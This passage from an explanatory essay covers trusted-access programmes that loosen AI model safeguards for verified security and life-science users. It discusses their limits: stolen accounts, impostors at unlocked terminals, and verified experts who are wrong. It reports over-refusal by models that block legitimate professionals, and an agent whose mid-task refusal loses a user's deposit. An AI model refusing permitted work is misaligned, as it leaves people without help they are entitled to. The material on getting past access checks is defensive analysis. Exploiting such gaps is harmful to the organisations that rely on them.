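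Both companies attach approval to an account, workspace or project, so typing "I'm a penetration tester" into a chat doesn't unlock anything. In Campbell and colleagues' data, mentioning authorisation in the prompt made models refuse more often, and students who defend a network would no longer have to do that. Both companies still keep some safeguards on for approved users, and OpenAI's newest Astra model keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users.

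Verifying an organisation doesn't verify everyone in it. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval automatically covers every user, including any who do no security work. Larger customers can restrict it to particular roles or workspaces, but they have to choose the right people themselves.

Biomedical access is narrower, as OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organisations. An organisation's representative must show a verifiable identity, an affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The terms also cover insider-risk controls, a named person who oversees access, and notice to OpenAI within 24 hours of suspected misuse. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), a separate model for life-science research has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September.

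Anthropic's Claude Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme, set up with the US government, that will give life-science professionals access to the company's Mythos models, and the first participants have enrolled. The programme was invitation-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*.

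OpenAI's list of approved uses includes clinical work, so a hospital could apply, but a pharmacist who wants access on her own doesn't fit the biology programme, however well qualified she is.

### Stolen accounts and honest mistakes

OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An attacker may take over an approved account instead of applying for one. Physical security keys make this harder, and replacing access keys regularly limits how long a stolen access key works. Anthropic currently requires replacement at least every seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment would work for an average of three and a half days or less. From 15 December, its Defense tier will no longer allow long-lived keys.

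These checks don't help if the thief uses an unlocked ward terminal where the nurse is logged in. The hospital could ask for the nurse's card and PIN again before each change to an order. That would stop many impostors but add a few seconds to each change.

A verified expert can also be wrong. In the earlier example of a supposed pharmacist who endorses 20 mg, passing a perfect identity check would raise the probability that 20 mg is correct from 39% to 69%. The check is valuable because it changes which answer the assistant should give, but it leaves a 31% chance that a genuine pharmacist has endorsed the wrong limit.

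A malicious pharmacist would also pass the identity check. Hospitals deal with this by requiring a second person to approve dangerous orders, and the gate can enforce that rule by requiring a token from each person. This fails only if both people make the same mistake or work together.

### Unsigned pages

Signatures work best inside an organisation that controls its own documents. Most web pages carry no signature from their author, so a research assistant that rejected every unsigned page would have almost no pages left to use. A secure connection shows which domain a page came from, but not who wrote it or whether the writer is a doctor.

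More signatures would help only if someone also decided which signers to trust, because an invented institute can sign its own reports. The software would also need a list of what each signer is authorized to decide.

### Privacy and exclusion

These checks require people to give up information. Anthropic may ask an individual for a passport and a live selfie, and it generally requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse. An independent researcher who studies abusive governments or companies may have good reason to avoid sharing this information.

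Others can't get in at all, either because Daybreak isn't available in their region or because they failed a verification that OpenAI's support staff can't override or explain. OpenAI has also removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its verification process, and they had to apply again. In a forum post titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports passing the identity check but still being turned down, and says Anthropic had approved them instantly. This is one unverified account, but it shows how two companies can reach opposite decisions about the same applicant.

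People without access still face the ordinary safeguards. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that these safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

A correct refusal can also do harm if it comes halfway through a task. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, an agent pays a deposit on a flat and then receives an excessive demand for the user's bank history and biometric ID. The security software stops the transaction, which protects the data but loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided that the flat was worth sharing the data. Bhatia and Neuman propose that the token should specify how to undo or repair an action if a later step fails.

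On the ward, the gate might block a new order after the assistant has cancelled the old one, leaving the patient with no prescription. The token could require the software to restore the old order and alert a pharmacist. Bhatia and Neuman worry that developers will put less effort into preventing such mistakes if recovery becomes easy and reliable. They acknowledge that this is a guess, and a hospital would still be better off with the recovery step.
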